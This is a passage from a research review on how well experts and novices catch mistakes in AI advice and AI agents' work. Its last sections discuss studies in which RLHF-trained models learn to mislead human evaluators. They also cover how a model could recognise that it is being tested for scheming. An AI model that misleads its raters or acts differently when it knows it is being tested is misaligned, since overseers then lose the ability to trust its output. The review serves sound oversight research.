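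This account is plausible, but nobody recorded what the participants were thinking. Varying when participants see the advice is a better test. If physicians resist bad advice because they already have a diagnosis in mind, they should resist it less when they see the AI's answer before forming one. Xu and colleagues had about half of the participants answer first and then see the AI's advice. The others saw the advice along with the image, answered, and then reconsidered with the advice hidden.

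The results suggest that physicians defer less to the AI when they judge a case themselves first, but the evidence is weak. Among physicians who received explanations in words, the share who were fully deferential (they got a case right only when the AI did) was 19 points higher when the AI came first. With 153 physicians spread over eight conditions, that is a difference of about four people. For lay people, the average rise was 8.4 points, which could be chance. The order made no measurable difference to either group's final accuracy. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's own department, therefore overstates the results when it concludes that clinicians' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first.

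### How resilient the physicians really were

Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient to the AI's mistakes, but their data are weak evidence for this. Without the AI, the physicians' first choice was right in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could have lowered their accuracy by at most 11.5 points, which is less than the lay people lost with a bare prediction.

There was probably even less room than that, because images that an AI gets wrong tend to be hard for people too. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026), dermatologists recognised 62.5% of basal cell carcinomas, a common skin cancer, in a set of ordinary images, but none in a set that AI models had misclassified.

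Accuracy also doesn't capture cases where bad advice leads a physician from one wrong diagnosis to another. For example, a physician might first think a rash caused by Lyme disease is psoriasis, then change to eczema because the AI suggests it. Her score stays the same because both answers are wrong. Nearly nine in ten of the physicians' first choices were wrong to begin with, so this could have happened often. It couldn't happen to the lay people, who had only two options. The physicians certainly paid attention to the AI, since the share of cases where the right diagnosis was among their three rose from 16.1% to about 60%.

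The medical students are a fairer comparison because they did the same task as the physicians. The share who were fully deferential was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval, 0.4 to 13 points). Participants who knew more about skin disease were also less likely to be deferential, regardless of group. So knowledge seems to help, though the 7-point difference is modest compared with the differences among radiology residents.

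Even this comparison is flawed, because the label "deferential" depends on outcomes, not on whether anyone changed their mind. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would miss all of the AI's two or three wrong cases about three quarters of the time, and so would usually be labeled deferential. If the students knew less dermatology than the physicians, more of them would get the label without deferring to the AI.

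Primary care physicians may also not count as experts here. They were right about one time in nine, though they were judging images without a patient to examine. Dermatologists may respond differently to explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 82.7% with explanations and 79.9% with predictions alone, although 20 of them did worse with the explanations.

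### Doctors who did no better than lay people

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that experience does not protect against wrong AI advice. The researchers asked doctors to treat 60 imaginary patients for an invented disease with an invented drug. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, which the doctors could have discovered because they learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered.

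In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, both among those labelled "highly sensitive" and among the others. The doctors treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others, when the correct answer was 50 for both. In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug was useless, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others. Internet users had made the same mistakes in the team's earlier experiments, but nobody has tested doctors and internet users side by side.

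The doctors' own choices made the false labels in the first experiment look true. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 48% of the others, because more of the first group got the drug. Anyone who kept a rough count of recoveries would think the AI was right. To see the mistake, a doctor had to compare treated with untreated patients within each label. The physician with the unwashed hands was misled in the same way. A difference in recovery rates can't explain the second experiment, where recoveries were equally common in both groups. Vinas and colleagues suggest that people in that experiment mistook frequent recoveries after frequent treatment for a sign that the drug worked.

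I think this shows only in a narrow sense that medical expertise fails to protect people from wrong AI advice. The doctors had practiced for more than ten years on average, but none of that experience concerned this disease or this drug.

The doctors were novices at this task by the definition used here, much like a chess master looking at shuffled pieces. The experiments do show that a medical career doesn't by itself make someone good at noticing that an AI's labels are worthless. Vinas and colleagues add that deferring may have been reasonable at first, since doctors learn to work within established classifications and these doctors had no other information about the patients. That defence is weaker for their final ratings, which they gave after seeing evidence from 60 patients.

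### Radiologists who trusted the AI too little

Other work suggests that experts' main mistake can be giving an AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their average performance. They moved towards the AI's answer, but not as far as its accuracy justified. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

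Giving the AI's predictions too little weight would, by itself, only have made the AI less useful. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, the harm came from radiologists also treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, when both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a disease has a 50% chance of being present, and a radiologist sees a shadow that makes her 80% sure of it. The AI also predicts 80%. If the two were independent, she should now be about 94% sure. But if the AI is responding to the same shadow, its prediction adds no information, and she should stay at 80%. In the experiment, AI predictions helped when the radiologists were uncertain and hurt when they were confident.

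These findings are compatible with people becoming less accurate when the AI's advice is wrong. Someone who gives a good AI exactly the right amount of weight will still do worse on the cases it gets wrong than they would have done alone, but they will gain more than they lose on the cases it gets right. So a fall in accuracy when the AI is wrong doesn't prove that a person trusts it too much. A novice may even be right to rely on the AI more than an expert does, because the novice has less knowledge to weigh against its advice, but the novice would still be a poor safeguard against its errors.

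*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), by an overlapping team, analysed 140 radiologists and found that years of experience, specialising in chest radiology, familiarity with AI tools and skill at reading X-rays unaided all failed to predict who benefited from the AI. The size of the AI's errors was a better predictor. By contrast, several studies in a systematic review, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, found that less experienced readers gained more, but many of the review's experience groups contained a single reader.

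When Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' unaided skill and their benefit from AI on the same cases, the weaker radiologists seemed to benefit more. With separate cases, the relationship was no longer significant. Using the same cases can exaggerate weaker radiologists' benefit, because a radiologist who has bad luck on a case will tend to do better on it the next time, with or without AI.

A similar problem may affect one of Xu and colleagues' results. They report that deferential lay people were less accurate before seeing any advice, at 65.8% against 72.5%. But both measures include the two photographs that the AI got wrong, and people who were already wrong about those were more likely to end up in the deferential group. A 40-point difference in the groups' unaided accuracy on those two photographs, with no difference on the other ten, would produce the whole gap.

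### What would reconcile the results

Experience seems to protect people from wrong AI advice when it gives them evidence about the case that is independent of the AI. The neuroradiologists knew what a harmless vessel loop looks like, and the advanced residents knew which findings call for a biopsy. The doctors treating an invented disease had no comparable knowledge of it, and their years of practice didn't make up for that.

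The studies also measure different outcomes. Yu and colleagues measured the AI's overall benefit, which combines the gain when it is right with the loss when it is wrong. If an AI is right 80% of the time, a novice might gain 20 points when it is right and lose 40 when it is wrong, while an expert might gain 12 and lose 8. Both would end up 8 points better off on average, so a study of overall benefit would find no effect of experience, even though the expert is much better at resisting the AI's mistakes. Yu and colleagues' participants were also all radiologists, and the difference between five and fifteen years in the job may matter less than that between a first-year resident and a specialist.

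The most experienced readers did badly under wrong advice in Dratsch and colleagues' study but held steady in Kim and colleagues'. The kind of error may explain the difference. Neighbouring BI-RADS categories have no sharp boundary, so a wrong category can look defensible, whereas a specialist can often clearly tell that a vessel loop is not an aneurysm. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

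A study could settle how experience changes the response to wrong AI advice by giving people at every level the same cases with no advice, right advice and wrong advice, with enough time between readings for them to forget the cases. The researchers would record both whether people switched to the AI's answer and whether their final answer was right. The cases would need to be easy enough for novices to get a fair number right without help, and the researchers would need to measure skill on a separate set. Kim and colleagues came closest to this design, but they had only three neuroradiologists, so they couldn't tell whether the neuroradiologists' steadiness is typical of the specialty or just of those three people.

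## Which errors experts and novices find in the work of AI agents

The neuroradiologists who dismissed the AI's false aneurysms had to judge one mark on one scan. An agent's finished work contains many decisions, and the reviewer usually didn't see the agent make them. Suppose someone asks an agent how customer complaints have changed over the year and gets back a chart and three paragraphs. The agent may have dropped undated complaints, or counted a customer who wrote four times as four complaints. The chart may not show either choice, so the reviewer has to work out what the agent decided before judging whether those decisions were sound.

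*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates how much people leave to a coding agent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a model read about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and attribute each meaningful decision to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20% of those about how to do it. One instruction set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Method errors usually come from decisions about how to do the work, which people mostly leave to the agent.

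### A prediction that can hardly fail

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* is the most detailed study of who catches such errors. Ma, Khadpe and colleagues watched 20 professionals at a large technology company (data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers, five of each) think aloud while they worked with a coding agent for 30 minutes. The participants had to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company, and present it in a notebook, a document that combines code, results and text. The dataset contained figures such as weekly hours in meetings, but nothing about who had left. In the instructions, the researchers pointed this out and told participants to deal with it.

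Someone therefore has to invent a stand-in for leaving, and an agent that gets only the instructions tends to choose one that ruins the result. Suppose it labels everyone who works more than 50 hours a week "likely to leave", then trains a model to predict that label from data that include working hours. The model predicts that Ana, who works 55 hours, will leave and that Ben, who works 40, will stay. It matches the label for nearly everyone because it has learned the agent's own definition, and its score doesn't depend on whether Ana actually left. If the agent had instead chosen people who work fewer than 30 hours, the model would have scored just as well with very different predictions.

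Data scientists call this label leakage, because the information that defines the answer has leaked into the inputs. It is a method error, since the code runs and the accuracy figure is correct but meaningless. The leak can be harder to spot than in this example. An agent might combine five columns into a risk score, label the highest scorers as leavers, then remove the score from the inputs but keep the five columns. The model can still reconstruct the score from those columns, even though removing it looks like a precaution.

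A reviewer can catch the leak by tracing how the agent built the label or by questioning the accuracy, which was typically above 90% when the agent worked from the instructions alone. An experienced analyst should doubt that meeting hours predict resignations so well.

Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 had a leak in their notebook, and none of the 11 noticed. Ma and colleagues classed participants as experts or novices by their self-rated data-science experience and confidence. Four of the six experts who trained a model had a leak, as did seven of the nine novices. With so few people, we can conclude almost nothing from that difference. Only two participants showed in their answers afterwards that they had noticed or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were experts. Two novices also had models without a leak, but no novice recognised the problem, so they may just have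 been lucky.

### Careful experts and unfinished notebooks

Experts more often explored the data first, split the task into parts and told the agent which method to use. Novices more often pasted in the instructions and left the method to the agent. This is how participants reviewed the agent's work, with the graders' average scores for how complete and how valid their notebooks were:

| Kind of review | People | Experts among them | Completeness | Validity |
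|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked over the surface | 9 | 3 | 79% | 52% |
| Asked the agent questions | 6 | 1 | 46% | 53% |
| Criticised the work and redirected the agent | 4 | 4 | 16% | 62% |

(The remaining participant refused to have the agent build anything.)

One designer sent only two prompts in the whole session, the instructions and a question about whether the prototype met all the requirements. His notebook was complete, but he couldn't answer any of the researchers' questions about how it worked. Another kept reading the agent's output but said she could not "really pick out issues".

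Both people who recognised the leak were among the four who criticised the agent's work. Three other experts worked much as most novices did, pasting in the instructions, leaving the building to the agent and skimming the result. One of them, a data scientist with more than ten years in the role, handed the work to three subagents, ignored their intermediate steps and ran out of time before he could review anything. He said he usually worked this way. Expertise evidently helps little when experts don't examine the work. Three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding their own notebook, although experts still averaged 51%, against 22% for novices.

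However, participants who looked at the work finished less of it. The seven who understood their work best had notebooks that were 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for the eleven who understood it less well. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which left out questions about parts that a participant hadn't built, so someone who had built little had less to explain. For example, one expert scored 100% on understanding with a notebook that was 12.5% complete.

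The time limit probably matters even more. Job candidates had several days to do this task without AI, while the participants had half an hour. With a full day, the careful experts might have finished and checked their notebooks. In half an hour, they finished so little that the study can't show how well they would have reviewed a complete notebook.

Checking also took time in the Python study. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time was presumably spent fixing the error. But participants who fixed it also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), which would fit with reading and thinking.

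People's own accounts of how closely they supervise an agent are unreliable. Seven of the 12 novices studied by Ma and colleagues were less involved than they had said they usually were, and none was more involved. Participants who trusted the AI more were also more confident in their notebooks at the end, but the graders did not rate those notebooks higher.

### Errors in the text and errors behind it

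The same 20 people then edited an analysis plan and critiqued a finished notebook, both without AI, so that the researchers could see what they noticed in work they hadn't helped to make. The plan and notebook were about which employees were using Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and whether using it was related to time spent in meetings and on email. The researchers had planted eight errors. Five were stated errors, which appeared in both the plan and the notebook, and three were claim–evidence mismatches, which appeared only in the notebook.

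| Planted error | Type | People who caught it in either task | In the notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed everyone who didn't use Copilot | Stated | 14 | 5 |
| Measured adoption in only one way | Stated | 12 | 8 |
| Compared departments but not levels of seniority | Stated | 12 | 9 |
| Used a bar chart of correlations for stakeholders | Stated | 8 | 4 |
| Used an arbitrary cut-off for correlations and read them as causes | Stated | 5 | 2 |
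| Scaled a chart so that tiny differences looked large | Mismatch | 3 | 3 |
| Described a data-cleaning step that the code didn't perform | Mismatch | 0 | 0 |
| Never said that the analysis had found no relationship | Mismatch | 0 | 0 |

Surprisingly, none of the 20 reviewers, including the eight experts, caught the last error, although they only had to compare the text with the numbers. The correlations were about −0.005, which indicates almost no relationship. The notebook explained what a high or a negative correlation would mean, but not what these correlations meant. Perhaps the passage looked so much like an ordinary interpretation that no one thought to check it.

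Overall, participants caught 51% of the stated errors and 5% of the mismatches, but this comparison is unfair because they had two chances to catch each stated error and only one to catch each mismatch. In the notebook alone, they caught 28% of the stated errors and 5% of the mismatches. The 28% may be too low, since someone who had already criticised a flaw in the plan might not have repeated the criticism. Mismatches still look much harder to catch, but there were only three, so the difference could partly reflect those particular errors. Some of the stated errors were also easy to question without any statistics. For example, anyone might ask why an analysis compares departments but not junior and senior staff.

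### Marketers who missed marketing errors

A reviewer who knows little about data analysis may still know a lot about the business behind the data. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested how much that knowledge helps. They recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience in programming or data science. Each read eight AI-generated analyses of sales data from a fictional TV company. Instead of code, participants saw plain-language descriptions, which the researchers had corrected where necessary to match what the code did.

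The conditions favoured careful checking. Every task included a note that the AI often made mistakes, participants had to restate its methods in their own words, and the three best at finding flaws earned a $6 bonus on top of $8.

Participants found many real flaws, including technical ones, but they caught none consistently. Often only one person noticed a flaw, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. One task asked why sales suddenly peaked on certain dates. The AI's answer ignored holidays, and most participants didn't object, though people in marketing surely know that holidays affect sales. In another task, the AI looked for the best way to increase sales but considered only values within the range the company had already tried, so it could never have suggested spending more on advertising than before. Nobody noticed, although spotting this takes no technical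 knowledge.

Some participants judged the general approach but not the result. A marketing associate praised the AI for comparing two models, but the better one had a mean squared error (the average squared difference between predicted and actual sales) of about 134 million. The square root of that is about 11,600, so the predictions were typically off by roughly that amount. Whether that is good depends on how much the company usually sells, which wasn't in the explanation.

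Virk and Liu conclude that people struggle to apply what they know in an unfamiliar technical setting. But the missing holidays were an omission, and participants were generally worse at noticing omissions than explicit mistakes. A marketer asked directly why TV sales peak would probably mention holidays, but may not think of them while reading someone else's confident answer, much as readers who know Noah built the ark can miss the error when a question names Moses instead. The study can't separate these explanations. It also had no data scientists for comparison, so it doesn't show how much better an expert would have done.

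In a second survey, Virk and Liu tested whether a clearer presentation would help. Eighteen new participants each read four analyses laid out in steps, and four that also gave two alternatives for each step. The steps helped most with one fairly obvious flaw. The AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Eight of nine people noticed this when they saw the steps alone, compared with five of ten in the first survey. With the alternatives added, only four of nine noticed.

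On four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, but not the flaws the alternatives pointed to. Alternatives may encourage people to think harder in general, and overly technical ones may distract them. The evidence is weak because only nine people saw each version and the second survey used newly generated analyses.

### What experienced users approve

Field data shows how people supervise agents in their own work, but rarely which of the agent's outputs were wrong. Much of this data also measures experience with the tool rather than knowledge of the task. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared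 with 5% for new users.

Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for problems. That is plausible, but users who have turned off approvals can object midway only by interrupting, so interruptions might rise even if people watched no more closely. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with errors. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

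According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of an agent's plans but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. Most single actions are harmless, so the low rejection rate doesn't prove that users are careless, and users may reject a sound plan because they want something else. Still, a plan lets users see some of the agent's decisions before they become hard to spot in the finished work. The careful experts in *Impact of Expertise and Trust* intervened at this stage, and developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) likewise began their oversight during configuration and planning.

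Reviewers who carefully check the result can also miss what the agent did along the way. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An agent might delete data or read a file of passwords while producing good code, and even an expert who read every line of that code would see no sign of those actions.

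Some field studies compare developers by experience in software or in a particular project. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) compared core and peripheral developers across 9,427 pull requests (proposed code changes) that agents had helped to write. Core developers were those who had written and reviewed the largest share of a project's changes. They took slightly more part in review discussions and more consistently made sure that automated checks had passed, while peripheral developers were more likely to accept changes without running any checks. Core developers seem somewhat more careful, but nobody knows how many errors either group let through.

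More experienced developers can also accept more of an agent's code. In a study of people using the coding tool Cursor by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago, an extra 6.6 years of work experience was associated with a 6% higher acceptance rate, according to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* Experienced developers may get better code because they give better instructions, or they may be less inclined to object, but we can't tell which from acceptance rates alone.

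Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions comes closest to measuring knowledge of the task itself. A model rated each user's expertise at the task. Novices' sessions ended in what Anthropic calls verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, such as a failed test, novices reached verified success 4% of the time, compared with 15% for experts.

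These figures have a milder version of the problem in the leaking notebooks. The model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected the agent more than the agent corrected the user. A session that went well could therefore make its user look more expert. Verified success required only the model's judgment that the session had succeeded and some firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit approval. A session in which a novice approved a leaking attrition model could therefore have counted as a success.

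## Whether cues learned from human mistakes work on AI mistakes

Reviewers can't check every line of a long piece of work, so experienced ones decide where to look partly from how people tend to go wrong. The auditors who could name the most likely causes of an odd figure had learned them from accounts where people had made those mistakes. A senior programmer reading a junior colleague's code first checks the places where juniors often make mistakes, such as dates and empty inputs. Messy code suggests to her that he was rushed or confused. If he hesitates when she asks about a step, he may not have understood it. If he got an easy part wrong, she will doubt the hard part too.

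Cues learned from human mistakes help reviewers catch people's errors because the same cause, such as haste or a gap in knowledge, tends to produce both the cue and the error. An AI agent could make the same error without showing the cue.

### What tidiness is worth as evidence

Suppose one piece of work in five has a bug. Among human authors, 60% of the faulty pieces are untidy, and so are 20% of the sound ones. That leaves 40% of faulty pieces and 80% of sound pieces tidy. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives the chance that a tidy piece has a bug:

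P(bug | tidy) = (0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.08 / 0.72 ≈ 11%

Tidiness has nearly halved the risk, so a reviewer is right to relax a little. Now suppose an AI makes just as many bugs, but 95% of its work is tidy whether or not it has one:

P(bug | tidy) = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 20%

A reviewer who applies the rule she learned from human work to a tidy piece by this AI will estimate an 11% risk of a bug when the risk is 20%. She does even worse if she uses tidiness to choose what to check. In 1,000 pieces of human work, the 280 untidy ones contain 120 of the 200 bugs, but in 1,000 pieces of AI work, only 50 are untidy, and they contain 10 of the 200 bugs.

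Untidiness can help a reviewer find bugs even when an AI's work is very tidy overall. If the AI's faulty work were untidy 10% of the time and its sound work 2%, an untidy piece would have a bug 56% of the time, compared with 43% for the human authors. Tidy work would still be faulty about 19% of the time, though, so a reviewer would learn almost nothing from seeing that a piece was tidy.

AI work does seem to lack some kinds of human untidiness. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025), people and language models formed plurals of invented words. Both sometimes wrote "sungi" as the plural of "sungus", but only the people made typos or added irrelevant words. A reviewer who treats typos as a sign of carelessness could not have used that cue on the models' answers. The example above, however, depends on how the tidiness of an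 AI's faulty work compares with that of its sound work, and there is little direct evidence on that.

### Different faults in code

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 functions that people had written for open-source projects with versions that language models wrote from each function's description. The models' versions had roughly half as many lines and branches. Automatic checkers looked for problems in both sets.

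In the Python code written by people, nearly half of the warnings were about code that accessed parts of a program marked as internal. The models' code more often accepted an input but never used it. In the C code, unused inputs made up 8% of the warnings for human-written code and 12% to 32% for code from the three models. Unused inputs could be a useful new cue for reviewers. If a function that calculates a price accepts a discount but never uses it, the model may have skipped a requirement.

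However, many of these warnings concern style or maintenance, and the code may still give the right answer. The comparison is also uneven because the human functions came from large projects, while the models were given only a description and could hardly use the internals of a project they hadn't seen.

The team's earlier study, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* by Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), compared Python and Java code and found more high-risk security flaws in the AI code than in the human code. When the team added C, they found the reverse in that language, where people made more of the serious memory errors. A reviewer who learned from Python that AI code is riskier would therefore be wrong about C.

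Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, looked at 86,726 AI-written programs that failed to compile or crashed. Even the larger models often made basic mistakes, such as using undeclared variables, and many programs lacked simple checks on their input. The models were mostly small or older and worked without a compiler. An agent that runs its own code would probably fix the undeclared variables before a reviewer saw them. It might well still leave out the input checks, because a program without them can run normally until someone enters something unexpected.

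In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), Tang, Chen and colleagues asked 28 programmers, mostly students, to repair code from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Participants thought that AI code had better syntax but weaker logic than human code, and that it contained different kinds of errors. In one task, Copilot's code for a lion referred to feathers instead of fur.

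The lion example shows that a strange mistake can be easy to catch. A reviewer who knows about lions can spot it without having seen anyone make it before. Knowledge of the subject should therefore help reviewers catch AI mistakes about as well as human ones. It is less clear whether knowledge of how people go wrong, which reviewers use to decide where to look when nothing stands out, also works on AI mistakes.

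### When an AI fails at something easy

How hard people find a task is one of the most useful guides to human error, but it seems to be a weak guide to AI error. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, compared people and language models on 400 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The correlation between people's success rates and the models' was only 0.30 to 0.34, where 1 would mean that both found the same puzzles hard. Between models, it was 0.49 to 0.82. A reviewer who skips the parts that a person would find easy therefore takes more of a risk with a model's work than with a person's.

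Some researchers call an error "non-human" when a person would be unlikely to make it. In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) count mistaking one dog breed for another as human-like and mistaking a dog for a cat as non-human. Their image classifier mislabeled 4,280 of 18,500 photographs, and 43% of those errors confused cats with dogs. They sorted errors by category and didn't test any people. For skin images, their non-human errors include classifying a malignant growth as benign, though they acknowledge that people make some of these errors too. Any reviewer can see that a cat isn't a dog but could easily miss the skin error.

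People tend to apply human standards when they judge an AI. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), Müller showed participants scenes near railway tracks in which a simulated AI had highlighted the people it detected. Participants' ratings depended partly on how plausible a miss looked to the human eye. Where the people stood relative to the tracks influenced the ratings most, even though the instructions had explained that the AI couldn't assess danger. Participants seem to have judged the AI partly as they would judge a human lookout.

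*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether failures on easy tasks discourage people from using an AI tool more than failures on hard ones. In the experiment, 577 US adults watched a tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them $0.50.

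More failures led to lower bids, with averages of $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21. Bids differed little between failures on easy and hard diagrams ($0.23 against $0.25, p = 0.16). This was surprising because two earlier studies had found that people think a system is less accurate when it fails on easy tasks. There were hints of the same reaction here. People's general expectations of AI fell slightly more after easy failures, and those who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy failures than after five hard ones.

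The average bid may be the wrong measure, though. Someone who has learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones. Someone who has learned the opposite should do the reverse, but their average bids could be the same. So the result doesn't show whether participants ignored the pattern or learned it well. They were also deciding whether to use the tool, which is a different task from finding its errors.

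### Mistakes that reviewers may not recognise

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that AI mistakes will be systematically harder to spot than human ones. Their paper is about using AI agents for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Much of this research has no clear test of success. For example, an experiment may show that a model behaves honestly in a laboratory, but someone then has to judge what that means for its behaviour elsewhere. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed, so some errors will get past reviewers whether people or AI agents do the research.

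Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to introduce "alien mistakes", which don't resemble human ones and which reviewers may miss even when they are easy to fix. For example, an agent might write a test of whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals in a file named "scheming_test.py". If the model can see the file name, it can tell that it is being tested, and its good behaviour no longer proves much. They say a human researcher is unlikely to do this, but a careless one might, since programmers are taught to give files descriptive names. Even so, a reviewer could read every line of the test and miss the flaw, because a clear file name is a good sign in ordinary code.

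They also argue that training can make a model's errors harder to catch, even if the model never tries to deceive anyone. Developers train models partly on human approval, which rewards work that looks right to raters, so training reduces the errors raters notice more than the errors they miss. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and raters would notice 50 of them. Training removes 40 of those 50, but only 10 of the others. The work now has half as many errors, but raters would notice only 10 of the remaining 50, so their catch rate has fallen from 50% to 20%.

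If training on human approval mainly removes the errors that raters notice, the errors that remain depend on who the raters were. A reviewer who checks work the way the raters did would miss most of the remaining errors. One who knows much more than they did could still catch some, so training on novices' approval might even widen the gap between expert and novice reviewers.

### The evidence that training has this effect

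The main experiment behind the training argument comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, September 2024), which studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, developers usually collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to get high predicted ratings.

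One task was to answer questions about a long story and argue for the answer. Wen and colleagues trained one model on ratings from that kind of task and another on general ratings of chatbot answers. The other task was programming. A pilot study had shown that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. People then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer about a story and ten for each program. This is the share of wrong answers that they caught:

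| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, ratings from that task | 59% | 35% |
| Story questions, general ratings | 53% | 30% |
| Programs | 70% | 52% |

Training made the models hardly any more accurate, but the evaluators' explanations suggest that familiar signs of error had disappeared. Before training, a model arguing for a wrong answer would sometimes start by defending one option and end by defending the other, which is perhaps the closest written equivalent of a colleague's hesitation. After training, its arguments were more consistent. Evaluators of programs often looked first for code that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model made that mistake less often. Its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas wrong programs from before training typically failed the first one.

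These results are weaker than they look. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut most of the stories too short for the model to work out the answer. The model that scored its arguments wasn't given the story, so the training could teach little besides sounding convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training on general ratings with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was learning to exploit the ratings.

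Their criticism doesn't settle the matter either. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model and their other changes, accuracy stayed low, yet the model still didn't learn to exploit the ratings. The missing text therefore can't be the whole explanation. They also didn't repeat the step of having people judge the answers. They found that training on the programming task had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't retrain that model. They accept the general idea that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment shows how large the effect is.

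Wen and colleagues also didn't compare evaluators with different levels of skill. All ten people who judged the programs were students with Python experience, so the study can't show whether experts' catch rate would have fallen as much.

### Familiar mistakes in unfamiliar places

Other evidence suggests that AI mistakes often resemble human ones. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes*, sorted the faults in code from GPT-4 and a Qwen model into 17 types. About 30% of the mistakes were missing or wrong conditions, such as failing to handle a special case, which programmers have looked for in each other's work for decades. The same paper cites earlier research in which Codex, an old OpenAI model, made errors similar to people's on programming puzzles.

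There are exceptions. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) attributes a substantial share of bugs to hallucination, where a model makes something up, such as a software library that doesn't exist. Human programmers rarely do this, so a reviewer may not think to check that a library is real.

The most detailed comparison comes from grid puzzles. LeGris and colleagues used a language model to search for small changes to the correct rule that would reproduce each wrong answer. In one puzzle, the correct rule was to colour the least common shape red. Many people instead coloured the rightmost shape, which fits the first two examples but not the third. Picking the wrong feature in this way was the most frequent error for both people and the models attempting the puzzles.

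LeGris and colleagues then tested whether a computer could tell human errors from model errors. Given one of each from the same puzzle, it picked out the human error 68% to 77% of the time when the model was less accurate than people. When the model was more accurate than people, it was right only 57% to 63% of the time, which wasn't reliably better than guessing. So the errors of better models looked more human. These results cover only the errors that the method could reproduce, which were about half of the human ones and 51% to 63% of the models', and the rest may be stranger.

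Together with the weak correlation in difficulty, this suggests that a reviewer's knowledge of what kinds of mistakes people make carries over to AI work better than their knowledge of where people make them. For example, a rule that fits most cases and fails on the last one is worth looking for in anyone's work, but an AI may make that mistake in a part that a competent person would never get wrong.

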